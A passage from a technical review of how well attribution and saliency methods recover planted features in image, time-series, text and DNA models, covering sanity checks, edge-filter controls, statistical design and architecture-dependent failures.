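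Measuring reliance can also be misleading. The expert had traced the ventricle in two of the 32 video frames. When the study replaced the ventricle in only those two frames, the transformer's prediction changed no more than when it replaced another area, presumably because the other 30 frames still showed the ventricle. This test alone would have led to the false conclusion that the transformer ignores the ventricle.

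### Edge filters and random maps

Random maps are a weak control for images because real attribution maps follow the structures in the picture. XAI-TRIS therefore also scores two edge filters and the image itself as if they were attribution maps. The Laplace filter gives high values where a pixel's brightness differs sharply from that of its neighbours. None of these controls uses a model, yet the Laplace filter beat nearly all attribution methods on some tasks.

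In the watermark study by Clark and colleagues, the attribution methods gave pixels under the watermark about twice the average importance, and the Laplace filter and the raw image showed the same pattern. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance for the attribution methods, 39% for the filter, and 51% for the raw image.

A map that scores no better than an edge filter may still be correct, because a network may rely on the edges of a shape, in which case its correct map would resemble the filter's output. The comparison with the filter shows only that a high score is not evidence of learning.

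### Untrained networks

An untrained network has learned nothing about the task, so whatever its attribution maps highlight must come from the architecture, the method and the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of an image network with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. The maps from the gradient and Grad-CAM changed, while those from Guided Backpropagation hardly did. With Integrated Gradients and input times gradient, the outline of a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had random weights.

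They trace part of this to the convolutional structure. Consider a network with one small filter $w$, a ReLU and a final sum over all positions. The gradient at pixel $(i, j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k,l} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 for active units and 0 for inactive ones. In an area of uniform brightness, all the units around a pixel are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, some units are active and others are not, and the gradient changes.

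For example, suppose a row of pixels has the values 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 and a network sums $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_{i+1} - x_i)$ over the row. Only the unit at the jump is active. The gradient is −1 at the third pixel, 1 at the fourth and 0 elsewhere (taking the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0), so it marks exactly the two pixels at the edge, even though the network has had no training.

The gradient map of a linear model with random weights is pure noise, because neighbouring pixels have unrelated weights. The same holds for the first layer of an untrained MLP. An untrained CNN can therefore produce a more plausible map than an untrained MLP, although neither has learned anything.

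The strength of the effect depends on the network and the method. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) proves that the gradient map of a random three-layer CNN approaches pure noise as the number of filters grows, so the edges in a single-filter example may disappear from the gradient maps of wide networks. Methods that use a network's activations could still show objects. *A Random CNN Sees Objects* (2021) reports that an untrained ResNet-50 can locate objects in photographs, whereas a vision transformer does much worse untrained than pretrained. The suggested reason is that ReLU units tend to switch off in smooth backgrounds as depth increases. Grad-CAM builds its maps from such activations, so it may give CNNs an advantage unrelated to learning.

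Testers should also score an untrained copy of every architecture. Suppose the CNN's maps score 0.45 before training and 0.60 after, while the MLP's score 0.10 before and 0.40 after. The trained CNN has the better maps, but training improved its score by only 0.15, compared with 0.30 for the MLP. An engineer looking for the shape may still prefer the CNN. But the untrained CNN already gets most of that score, so the CNN's higher score is poor evidence that its maps recover learned features better.

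Random weights may differ from trained ones in other ways, such as their size. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised the labels of over 95% of the training images, though their accuracy on new images was no better than chance. Integrated Gradients maps for these networks still showed the shape of handwritten digits. In a test with planted shapes, a network trained on shuffled labels would have realistic weights, but its training would not have favoured the shape.

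### How many networks to train

Attribution maps vary with the random seed, so each architecture needs to be trained several times. In the watermark study, Clark and colleagues trained 25 networks for each condition, using five random initializations for each of five data splits.

More test images can't replace more networks, because all scores from one network share the peculiarities of its training. With $M$ networks and $N$ images for each, the standard error of the average score is roughly

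$$\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{network}}^2}{M} + \frac{s_{\text{image}}^2}{MN}}$$

where $s_{\text{network}}$ is the standard deviation between networks and $s_{\text{image}}$ the standard deviation between images for one network. If these are 0.05 and 0.20, five networks with 2,000 images each give a standard error of 0.022. Treating all 10,000 scores as independent would give 0.002, which is 11 times too small and would make trivial differences look significant. Using ten times as many images would barely help, but training 20 networks would halve the error to 0.011.

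The simplest solution is to average each network's scores, then compare the averages between architectures. Claims about CNNs and transformers in general also require testing several designs of each. Nishankar and colleagues compared 11 attribution methods using eight networks as the units of analysis. With so few networks, two methods' average ranks had to differ by more than 5.3 places before the test could separate them.

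### What to fix and report

Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution is meaningful only relative to the choices behind it, such as the baseline and the way of removing features, and that studies should report those choices. Testers comparing architectures should also make these choices before seeing the scores. Otherwise they may tune the method for one architecture and mistake the improvement for an effect of the network.

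The choice of baseline can matter more than a much more elaborate change to the method. Several recent methods replace both the black baseline and the straight path of Integrated Gradients with the output of a large generative model. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) varied the baseline and the path separately on three datasets and two networks. A random noise baseline with the ordinary straight path matched or beat the generative methods. Averaging over 16 such baselines ranked first among 15 methods on seven of nine scores.

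Whether a tester keeps or ignores the signs of attributions can also change which method seems best. On ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues found that ignoring the signs lowered the IDSDS of Integrated Gradients from 0.20 to 0.11 but raised that of input times gradient from 0.07 to 0.10. Ignoring signs can also hide failures. In Adebayo and colleagues' tests, the signed maps of both methods lost all correlation with the originals almost as soon as the top layers had random weights, although the unsigned maps still looked similar. Testers should therefore choose one treatment for the main comparison and report the other as a check. They should also explain the same output for every architecture, preferably the class score before the softmax, because almost every method got a lower IDSDS when attributions were computed after the softmax.

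Since Grad-CAM can't use the same layer in every architecture, Nishankar and colleagues used the standard layer for each network and did not search for a better one. A search is acceptable if every architecture gets the same number of attempts and the tester selects the layer on separate images.

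## Results for small image classifiers

In 2023, Clark and colleagues scored 16 attribution methods on the XAI-TRIS images and found that no architecture gave the best maps on every task:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear | Logistic regression, the MLP and the CNN scored about the same for most methods |
| Multiplicative and XOR (fixed positions) | The MLP did relatively better |
| Moved and rotated | The CNN did best |

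The scores appear as box plots without listed medians, so the order of the architectures is clearer than the size of the gaps. The phrase "relatively better" could mean that the MLP's maps beat the CNN's on the fixed-position tasks, or only that the MLP did better on those tasks than on the moved shapes.

Differences in accuracy between the networks don't explain the pattern well. The CNN's maps of the moved shapes were better even with smoothed noise, where both networks were almost perfectly accurate. On the fixed-position tasks, the MLP was never more accurate than the CNN, so accuracy gave the MLP's maps no advantage.

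For a given network, task and background, most attribution methods scored similarly, and Clark and colleagues declined to name a best one. The exception was permutation importance, which shuffles one pixel's values across images and measures how much the predictions worsen. It did well for the CNN on many tasks but poorly for the MLP, probably because the two networks responded differently to changes in single pixels. Gradients passing through different layers can't explain the gap, since the method uses only a network's predictions.

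Clark and colleagues acknowledge that one MLP and one CNN cannot represent all MLPs and CNNs. They say there are too many possible architectures to cover, and offer the experiment as a demonstration that others can extend.

### Does tolerance to position explain the ranking?

Clark and colleagues suggest that the CNN may suit shapes that move and rotate, while the MLP may suit shapes in fixed places, but they did not test this separately. The idea is more plausible for movement than for rotation, because a convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position but needs different filters for a rotated shape.

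Even this CNN's tolerance to movement is limited. Its pooling moves one pixel at a time, so the grid shrinks little, and its output layer has a separate weight for every position. The network therefore still has to learn that a T means the same thing in each part of the image.

A direct test would be to average each filter's responses over the whole image before the output layer, so that the CNN treats nearly all positions alike. If the explanation is right, the CNN's attribution maps should improve on the moved shapes and get worse on the fixed ones.

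### A fault that both architectures share

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, found that variation in a feature's position can degrade the attribution maps of both MLPs and CNNs. Each of their BlockMNIST images has two 28 by 28 pixel blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same line drawing of a square with diagonals, whatever the class. The digit is in the top block in half of the images and in the bottom block in the rest.

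An MLP and ResNet-18, an 18-layer CNN, both reached 99.99% accuracy. Setting every pixel of the uninformative block, which contained the drawing, to zero left almost all predictions unchanged, so neither network needed the drawing. Yet the gradient maps of both networks highlighted the drawing as well as the digit.

Shah and colleagues then trained new networks on images with the digit always at the top. The gradient maps of both architectures now highlighted the digit and largely ignored the other block. The results were the same for other pairs of digits and for a version with all ten digits.

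They call the fault feature leakage: the map for one image also highlights places where the informative feature appears in other images. A simplified dataset shows how this happens. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is $+1$ or $-1$ and gives the label, and the other nine are zero. A network can solve this by adding up the first five numbers:

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

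The gradient is 1 for all five, although only one contains the signal in each input. It is 0 for the last five, where the signal never appears.

Shah and colleagues proved that, even with a little noise in the data, a very wide MLP with one hidden layer has a solution of this kind that separates the classes by the largest possible margin. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds this solution, but the MLPs they trained, with 10,000 hidden units, spread their gradients equally over the five positions.

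The theorem covers only MLPs, but the same reasoning applies to CNNs. Any network that has to recognise a digit in either block must respond to digit-like strokes in both. An MLP learns separate weights for the two blocks and a CNN can reuse its filters, but in both, the gradient reflects sensitivity to digit strokes in the block without the digit. If the digit is always in the same block, the network can classify it without that sensitivity.

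However, CNNs do not automatically treat all positions alike. The accuracy of models trained with the digit at the top fell from 100% to about 55% when the digit moved to the bottom. Shah and colleagues explain that units in a ResNet's last layer receive input from so much of the image that they can detect a feature's position from the image's borders. This is another reason to be cautious about the explanation of the XAI-TRIS ranking.

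The leaking gradient is arguably correct, since the output would change if strokes of a digit appeared in the other block. Shah and colleagues concede that this is intuitive in hindsight, but reply that a reader of the map would take the highlighted drawing for a reason behind the prediction. No image in the data has a digit in both blocks, so the gradient describes a response to images the network never has to handle.

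Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation, LRP and occlusion also leaked on both architectures. Keeping the digit in a fixed position stopped the leakage for all five methods on the MLP. On ResNet-18, LRP still highlighted the drawing, so this failure did depend on the architecture.

Adversarial training removed the leakage, which had persisted after a change in architecture. In this method, a network learns from images with small alterations designed to cause errors. After this training, the gradient maps of both the MLP and ResNet-18 highlighted only the digit.

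Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They trained one new network on only the 20% of pixels with the largest gradients and another on only the 20% with the smallest. If large gradients mark informative pixels, the first network should be more accurate. For three CNN designs with normal training, its advantage was about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points. With adversarial training, it was about 15 points. The training method therefore mattered more than the choice among these CNNs, although retrained networks may use different pixels from the original.

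### Why a moving shape can still get a good map

The XAI-TRIS CNN did best on the task where shapes move, although leakage should make maps worse there. Results in *AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) help resolve this conflict. Katakam trained a 234-parameter CNN on the 8 by 8 pixel version of XAI-TRIS with white noise. The table shows the share of importance that fell on the four pixels of the shape in the image, for which chance level is 0.0625.

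| Method | Linear | Multiplicative | Moved and rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.300 | 0.167 | 0.348 |
| Gradient, weighted by training average | 0.456 | 0.286 | 0.357 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.365 | 0.062 | 0.784 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.023 | 0.101 |

On the moved shapes, the gradient placed about a third of its importance on the shape, and Integrated Gradients placed more than three quarters there. Leakage would explain the gradient's low score, since the network also has to be sensitive to shapes in other places. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's value, and these values are large on the strong shape and mostly small elsewhere. In the five-number example, this multiplication assigns all the importance to the number that contains the signal. The multiplication can't help in BlockMNIST because the uninformative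 drawing also consists of bright lines.

The second row shows Katakam's own method, which multiplies the gradient at each pixel by its typical size there across the training images. It helped when the shapes had fixed positions but hardly at all when their positions varied, because the typical gradient then spreads over the whole image.

Multiplying by the pixel's value may also be why Integrated Gradients did no better than chance on the multiplicative task. The shape in this task pulls pixel values towards zero, so the method gives little credit to the pixels that the shape has changed. Katakam instead blames noisy gradients. Katakam's ground truth also leaves out the place where the other shape would have been, so a map that correctly highlights that empty place gets a lower score.

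The XOR scores look wrong, so they are poor evidence for Katakam's conclusion that every method fails on that task. A random map should score about 0.125, because the two shapes cover 8 of the 64 pixels, but it scored 0.001. This would happen if the scoring counted dark shapes as negative, so that credit for bright and dark shapes cancelled out.

### Watermarks and brightness

If the high scores on moved shapes come partly from the shapes' strong pixel values, conspicuous features should attract importance even when they say nothing about the class. The 2026 watermark study by Clark and colleagues bears this out. The table shows the importance of a pixel under the watermark relative to the average pixel, for cat images with a watermark:

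| Watermark in the training images | Deconvolution | Integrated Gradients | LRP ($\alpha\beta$ variant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 1.38 | 1.89 | 2.11 |
| Half of each | 1.36 | 1.72 | 1.77 |
| None | 1.82 | 2.44 | 3.18 |

The watermark got the most importance in maps from networks trained without watermarks, so the maps did depend on training. Training explained 10% to 33% of the variation between the last two groups, but very little between the first two, which a user would need to tell apart to detect a misleading shortcut. Clark and colleagues consider conspicuousness the main cause, but accept that novelty and informativeness may contribute.

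In a second experiment, the researchers trained CNNs to distinguish animals from vehicles in photographs stored as hue, lightness and saturation. For one group of networks, they darkened half of the animal photographs and brightened half of the vehicle photographs. These networks used brightness, since their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer predicted the class. The researchers trained a second group on photographs with brightness changes unrelated to the class, and a third on photographs with no brightness changes.

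Four of the five methods gave the lightness values more importance in bright photographs and less in dark ones, in all three groups of networks. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness slightly more importance in both darkened and brightened photographs, but only for the networks that had learned to use brightness.

Part of this result follows from the attribution formulas. If a linear model gives a lightness value a weight of 2, input times gradient gives it a score of 0.4 when the value is 0.2 and 1.6 when it is 0.8. Both scores correctly measure how much the output changes relative to an input of zero, but they don't show whether the model has learned that brightness predicts the class.

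The study used only CNNs. Clark and colleagues reply that their design is standard, and that without a theory of how architecture affects attribution maps, better results on another architecture would give users little guidance. The second reply is weak because if an MLP's or a transformer's maps could distinguish informative watermarks from uninformative ones, users would benefit from knowing that even without a theory.

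### Smoothed backgrounds and the edge filter

In *XAI-TRIS*, smoothing the background usually lowered the attribution methods' scores, most clearly in mass accuracy for the moved shapes. Clark and colleagues attribute the drop to suppressors. But because their ground truth is based on the data, a map also scores lower when it correctly shows that a network uses the surrounding pixels.

They defend this ground truth by saying that a test can objectively measure a feature's relation to the label. They also argue that tests of whether a map is faithful to the model reward maps that credit suppressors. But they admit that such a strict benchmark could lead someone to reject a method that is fit for its purpose.

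With smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace edge filter beat nearly all the attribution methods on the moved shapes and on XOR. On the moved shapes, it scored higher than every method applied to the MLP and nearly as high as the best method applied to the CNN.

The filter subtracts four times a pixel's value from the sum of its four neighbours. In the smoothed noise, neighbouring pixels are almost equal, so the filter reduces the background to about 1.4% of its original strength. It makes white noise about 4.5 times as strong. After filtering, only the edges of the shape stand out against a smoothed background.

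The filter performed better than the attribution methods even though the scoring did not favour it. Clark and colleagues compared the earth mover's scores of four idealised maps, and the one that showed only the shape's outline scored lowest. The filter probably produces something close to that outline.

### Whitening the data

If correlated noise causes the drop in scores, removing the correlations before training should help. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested this on the 8 by 8 pixel images in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*. Whitening transforms the data so that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The whitening methods they used keep one value per pixel, so the attributions still form an image. They trained logistic regression, an MLP and a CNN on each version of the data and required at least 80% accuracy.

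Three closely related kinds of whitening raised the average scores almost to the level for white noise. Two other techniques helped less: Cholesky whitening, which removes correlations pixel by pixel in a fixed order, and partial regression, which subtracts from each pixel the part that is predictable from the other pixels.

These averages combine all three architectures. Clark and colleagues report that the improvement varied substantially between architectures and between attribution methods, but they don't say which architectures gained more. The study therefore doesn't establish whether whitening would narrow the gap between the MLP and the CNN.

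They also worked out the case of two features, one informative and one a suppressor. Only partial regression reduced the suppressor's weight to zero. Suppose $x_1 = y + \eta_1$ and $x_2 = \eta_2$, where the two noises are equally strong and have a correlation of 0.8. Partial regression replaces the first feature with

$$x_1' = x_1 - 0.8\,x_2$$

The best linear model then needs only $x_1'$, so a gradient map of the new features assigns zero attribution to the suppressor, $x_2$. The map does not show that $x_2$ still affects the prediction through $x_1'$, which now includes it.

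With many pixels, even this zero weight is not guaranteed, because each new value mixes in all the other pixels, including those of the shape. That may be why partial regression did poorly on the images despite working perfectly for two features.

PatternLocal, the method proposed in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), leaves the network and its data unchanged. It fits a linear approximation to the network around one image, as LIME does. It then scores each feature by its covariance with the approximation's output, as the Pattern method does, but only across training images similar to that one.

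PatternLocal consistently beat the other methods on XAI-TRIS images classified by an MLP. Its developers tuned every method's settings on separate images from the benchmark, where the correct pixels are known. With real data, users would have to choose the settings without knowing the correct pixels.

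## Results for time series, text and DNA

The small-image tests compared an MLP with a CNN. Tests on time series and text add recurrent networks and transformers, and tests on DNA change single components of a CNN.

### A benchmark for time series

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) planted patterns in artificial time series. Each series has 50 features measured at 50 time steps, or 2,500 values. At the informative positions, they added 1 to the background for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. In the simplest layout, these positions form a box in the middle of the series. In other layouts, the box is smaller, moves around, or covers only a few features or time steps. In two layouts, the class depends on where the pattern appears. Ten layouts and seven kinds of background, from white noise to waves, give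 70 datasets.

They applied ten attribution methods to four architectures: an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a transformer, and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which is a CNN for long sequences. They reported results for models with over 95% accuracy.

Even a model that passes this high accuracy threshold may rely on only a few of the informative values. With white noise of standard deviation 1, the formula from the pixel example gives a best possible accuracy of $\Phi(\sqrt{n})$ for a network that uses $n$ informative values. Three values are enough for 95.8%, and the large boxes contain at least 875. A map that leaves most of the box blank may therefore be correct. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not need every informative feature.

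The researchers used a form of gradual deletion to find out which values the models needed. They selected the highest-scoring values that together held 10% of a map's importance, replaced them with fresh draws from the known background distribution, and measured the model's accuracy. They repeated this for 20%, 30% and so on. The replacements look like ordinary background, which avoids most of the unfamiliarity that deletion usually causes, although the training data never contains a box with holes in it.

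They also compared the selected values with the planted pattern. Precision is the share of the selected values' importance that falls on the pattern. Recall is the share of the pattern's total importance that the selected values contain. Recall defined this way doesn't penalize a map for missing most of the pattern. A map that puts all its importance on one informative value and none on the other 874 has perfect recall, because those 874 values add nothing to the total.

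Architecture affected precision and recall the most, and the attribution methods hardly differed. For the LSTM, replacing the highlighted values lowered accuracy no faster than replacing random ones. For the TCN, replacing the values highlighted by the gradient and SmoothGrad lowered accuracy fastest on all datasets. But the methods with the steepest drops in accuracy usually had the lowest precision and recall.

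### The right time step but the wrong feature

The maps often highlighted the informative time steps, but they highlighted nearly all the features in those steps. Suppressors can't explain this, because Ismail and colleagues generated each feature's background independently.

The problem depended on how the network received the data. When an ordinary CNN received the series as images, its gradient maps picked out the informative features within each time step. For images of handwritten digits converted to time series, the TCN's maps were hard to read when the input had 28 features over 28 time steps, but clear when the same pixels were arranged as one feature over 784 steps.

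Ismail and colleagues leave the exact mechanism open, but the first layer offers a partial explanation. A recurrent network or transformer usually begins by combining all the features of a time step. If $z_{k,t}$ is the input to unit $k$ at step $t$, and $w_{ki}$ is the unit's weight for feature $i$, then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,t}} = \sum_k w_{ki} \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_{k,t}}$$

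The last factor depends on the time step but not on the feature. When a step matters, the gradients of all its features tend to grow together, and only the fixed weights can make them differ. If the informative features change from one series to the next, the network needs substantial weights for all of them, much as the BlockMNIST networks had to respond to digits in both blocks. A TCN's filters also combine all features, over several neighbouring steps. An image CNN's filters cover only a few features at a time, so the gradient can be large for one feature and small for another at the same step.

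This explanation covers only gradient-based methods. The problem with occlusion was simpler. Ismail and colleagues replaced the features of a time step in groups, which makes it hard to tell apart the features within a group.

### Rescaling the maps or changing the network

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores time steps and features separately:

1. Compute an attribution map $R(X)$ with any method.
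2. Set all features at time step $t$ to zero, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes in all its scores. This gives the time score $\Delta_t$.
3. For each step whose time score exceeds a threshold, do the same with one feature at a time. This gives the feature scores $\Delta_i$.
4. Multiply the two scores to get the importance of feature $i$ at step $t$.

For 50 features and 50 time steps, this can require 2,550 extra maps. A version that removes each time step once and each feature once requires only 100.

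Most of the benchmark's scores appear only in plots, but Ismail and colleagues list some for the TCN. Each figure is the area under a curve across levels of replacement:

| Method | Precision, fixed box | Recall, fixed box | Precision, moving box | Recall, moving box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.328 | 0.457 | 0.229 | 0.394 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 0.451 | 0.247 | 0.395 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.435 |
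| Gradient with rescaling | 0.381 | 0.471 | 0.326 | 0.456 |

Rescaling gave the best scores, but they were still low. The large boxes cover more than 35% of the values, so a random map would have a precision of about 0.35 at each level. The chance level for the area depends on which levels it includes, but the rescaled maps' scores are probably not far above it.

Rescaling visibly improved the maps for all architectures and most attribution methods. The exceptions were SmoothGrad and Gradient SHAP, probably because both add random noise, which changes the map even when nothing else changes. Since the networks were the same before and after rescaling, the original attribution method must have missed something the network used wherever the maps improved.

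However, rescaling the gradient fails on a linear model, the simplest control. A linear model has the same gradient for every input, so all the time scores are zero and the rescaled map is blank. Input times gradient avoids this because its scores depend on the input values.

Input-cell attention, which Ismail and colleagues proposed in 2019 to stop the importance of early inputs from fading, changes the network instead of the saliency map. It lets the LSTM draw directly on inputs from other time steps. This gives early inputs a shorter path to the output, so their gradients are less likely to vanish. But the network may also learn to use different features, so we can't tell from a better map whether the learning or the attribution improved.

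More recent studies also plant patterns in time series. In one dataset from *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), both classes contain the same wave at a random position and differ only in its length, which is 20% of the series in one class and 40% in the other. It therefore isn't obvious which part a correct map should highlight. In *xaitimesynth*, Baer (2026) points out that each study still builds such data from scratch, and offers a software package that generates the series and scores the maps. Shared data would make it easier to check whether architecture matters as much as it did in the 2020 benchmark.

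### Planting shortcuts in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested an LSTM and BERT, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of text. The models classified short excerpts from film reviews, full film reviews, and Wikipedia comments that were either toxic or harmless. Bastings and colleagues made each training set 20% larger by copying some of its texts, inserting made-up words, and setting the label according to one of three rules:

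| Shortcut | Rule |
|---|---|
| Single word | One made-up word means class 0 and another means class 1 |
| Word in context | The same, but only if a third made-up word also appears |
| Ordered pair | Both class words appear, and whichever comes first gives the class |

For the two rules that involve more than one word, they also inserted single made-up words into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so a made-up word on its own did not reliably indicate the label.

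On a test set in which every text contained a shortcut that determined its label, the models trained with shortcuts reached at least 99.7% accuracy, while models trained on the original data reached 50%. The shortcut models must therefore have learned to use the made-up words. They were also nearly as accurate as the original models on ordinary texts, with an average drop of at most 0.6 percentage points.

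This check can't show whether a model learned the whole word-in-context rule. Every text in the test set contains the context word, so a model could ignore it and still get every answer right. A correct map of such a model would highlight only the class word, which is half of the ground truth. The LSTM's gradient maps did find about half. But on the Wikipedia comments, LIME, which removes words and observes the output, ranked 96% of the ground-truth words at the top, including context words. So the LSTM did use the context word, at least in that case, and the gradient maps missed it.

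The main score is precision: the share of the one or two top-ranked words that belong to the shortcut. A random ranking scores at most 0.1. These are averages over the three datasets and three shortcuts, calculated from the published figures:

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Gradient, mean of the vector | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Input times gradient | 0.82 | 0.44 |
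| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of unknown or masked words | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The best method for BERT was among the worst for the LSTM. LIME did about equally well on both. Because LIME uses only the models' outputs, this suggests that the two models relied on the shortcuts to a similar degree. If so, the large differences in the gradient-based methods' results come mostly from how well each method suits the network, not from what the networks learned.

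Some failures are not visible in the averages. For the LSTM, input times gradient had perfect precision on the single-word shortcut in all three datasets, but only 0.35 on the word-in-context shortcut in full film reviews. In those reviews, a user would have had to go through the 212 highest-ranked words on average to find both parts of the shortcut. Testing only on single-word shortcuts would have missed this failure.

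Bastings and colleagues used one trained model for each combination, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The LSTM and BERT differ in size and pretraining as well as architecture. BERT has 109 million parameters and was extensively pretrained, while the LSTM has about 5 million and starts with only its word vectors pretrained.

### Turning a gradient vector into one score

A language model represents each word as a vector of several hundred numbers, and the gradient has one component for each of them. To rank the words, a tester has to reduce each gradient vector $g$ to a single score. The choices in this test include

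$$\lVert g \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j g_j^2}, \qquad \frac{1}{d}\sum_j g_j, \qquad g \cdot x = \sum_j g_j x_j$$

where $x$ is the word's vector and $d$ its number of components. The last formula is input times gradient, added up over the components.

Suppose one word has the gradient $(3, -3)$ and another has $(0.5, 0.5)$, and both have the vector $(1, 1)$. The gradients' lengths are 4.24 and 0.71, so length ranks the first word higher. The mean of the gradient's components (0 and 0.5) and its dot product with the word's vector (0 and 1) both rank the second word higher. The first word's vector strongly affects the output, but the positive and negative components of its gradient cancel in the mean and the dot product.

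In BERT, whether the gradient worked at all depended on how it was reduced to one number. The vector's length put the shortcut words at the top almost every time, and the sum of absolute values worked as well. The mean and the dot product found fewer than half of the shortcut words. All four scores use the same gradient, so BERT's gradient contained the information that the mean and the dot product lost.

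Layer normalisation may be part of the reason, although Bastings and colleagues do not discuss it. BERT normalises each word's vector, together with information about the word's position, before the first attention layer. Input times gradient scores nearly cancel across such a layer, so the dot product of a word's vector and its gradient is close to zero even when the word determines the prediction.

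Normalisation would also explain why Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline had almost the same precision as input times gradient in BERT. The path from zero only rescales the input vectors, and normalisation removes that change in scale, so the gradient keeps its direction. Precision rose with BERT's mask token as the baseline, where the path does more than rescale the vectors.

Bastings and colleagues hypothesize instead that the gradient's length worked better in BERT than in the LSTM because BERT's skip connections make the gradient less noisy, but they did not test this. Removing the skip connections would also change how the model trains, so a fair test would require checking again that the model relies on the shortcut.

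In 2025, Integrated Gradients also largely missed the trigger word planted in the *XAI-Units* language model, so its weakness is not limited to BERT.

### Whole and partial motifs in DNA

Proteins called transcription factors control genes by binding to short patterns in DNA, known as motifs. Biologists train networks to predict where a factor binds, then examine the networks to find its motif. Many look at the filters in the first layer of a CNN, assuming that each filter has learned a motif.

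Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, tested this assumption on 25,000 artificial sequences of 200 letters. Each sequence contained one to five motifs from a set of 12 transcription factors, and the network had to predict which factors' motifs were present. The CNN had two convolutional layers, each followed by max pooling. Koo and Eddy varied the first pooling step and adjusted the second so that the final part of the network always received the same number of inputs.

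| First pooling window | AUROC | First-layer filters that match a planted motif |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pooling) | 0.972 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.966 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.964 | 97% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 98% |
| 50 | 0.961 | 92% |
| 100 | 0.958 | 88% |

The networks were about equally accurate, but their first layers had learned different things. Suppose one filter detects CAC and another detects GTG. A small pooling window preserves their order and spacing, so the next layer can recognise CACGTG. A window of 20 letters discards this information, so the next layer can't distinguish CACGTG from GTGCAC. The first layer then has to learn the whole motif, because no later layer can assemble it.

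Filter size mattered less than pooling. Filters of 9 letters almost never matched a planted motif when the pooling window was 4, but over 90% did when it was 25, even though they captured only part of the longer motifs. Filters of 3 letters were too short to learn a motif, but a network using them still reached an AUROC of 0.968 with a pooling window of 2, because later layers combined the motif fragments. The AUROC fell to 0.648 with a window of 50, because the later layers could no longer combine them.

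Koo and Eddy also kept the pooling window at 2 but shortened the second layer's filters from 5 positions to 1, so that this layer could no longer combine neighbouring fragments. About three quarters of the first-layer filters then matched a planted motif. This supports their explanation, since the pooling was the same.

A network with partial motifs in its first layer may still have learned the whole motifs in a later layer. In the network without pooling after the first layer, 85% of the second-layer filters matched a planted motif. The architecture had changed where the network stored the motifs, so someone who inspected only the first layer would miss the whole ones.

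The results were similar for real DNA. The share of first-layer filters that matched a relevant motif rose from 2% without pooling to 75% with a window of 25, while the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.918 to 0.903. Koo and Eddy suggest that real DNA contains a greater variety of patterns, and that a network can represent more of them by combining fragments.

These results describe filters rather than attribution maps. An attribution method traces each letter's effect through the whole network, so in principle it can recover a motif from any layer.

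### Exponential activations

Koo's group then got first-layer filters to learn whole motifs without heavy pooling by replacing that layer's ReLU with an exponential function. If a filter's response is 4 at a motif and 1 in the background, the motif's response is still four times as large after ReLU, but about 20 times as large after the exponential. The exponential also amplifies any strong background response, which later ReLU layers may be unable to correct, so the filter has to learn to respond weakly to everything except the motif.

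On the same 12-motif task, about 94% of the first-layer filters matched a planted motif when the networks used an exponential activation, in both a network with little pooling and a deeper one. With ReLU, hardly any did, though accuracy was similar. A ReLU with a slope of 400 did not help, so the effect does not come from large responses alone. Other activation functions worked once the researchers shifted and rescaled them to resemble the exponential near zero.

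The group also tested attribution maps directly, using a new task in which a network had to decide whether a sequence contained at least three motifs from a set of five factors. The networks with exponential activations gave the best maps for every attribution method tested, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients and in silico mutagenesis, which changes one letter at a time and records the change in output. Accurate networks did not always give good maps, and a deep network with sigmoid activations in its first layer predicted well but had poor ones.

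Exponential activations improve the maps from mutagenesis, a method that runs the network only on valid DNA sequences and doesn't use gradients. Unreliable gradients can't distort these maps, so the improvement must come from a change in how the network responds to mutations. At least part of the benefit of exponential activations therefore comes from what the network learned.

In *ExplaiNN*, Novakovsky, Fornes and colleagues (2023) used exponential activations in a more restricted architecture, which adds up the outputs of many small CNNs with one filter each. They trained it on real binding data for 50 transcription factors, whose motifs fall into 33 groups. With 100 filters, the network recovered 19 of the groups. DeepLIFT recovered 20 from a more complex network with convolutional and recurrent layers, after the researchers clustered its scores into motifs.

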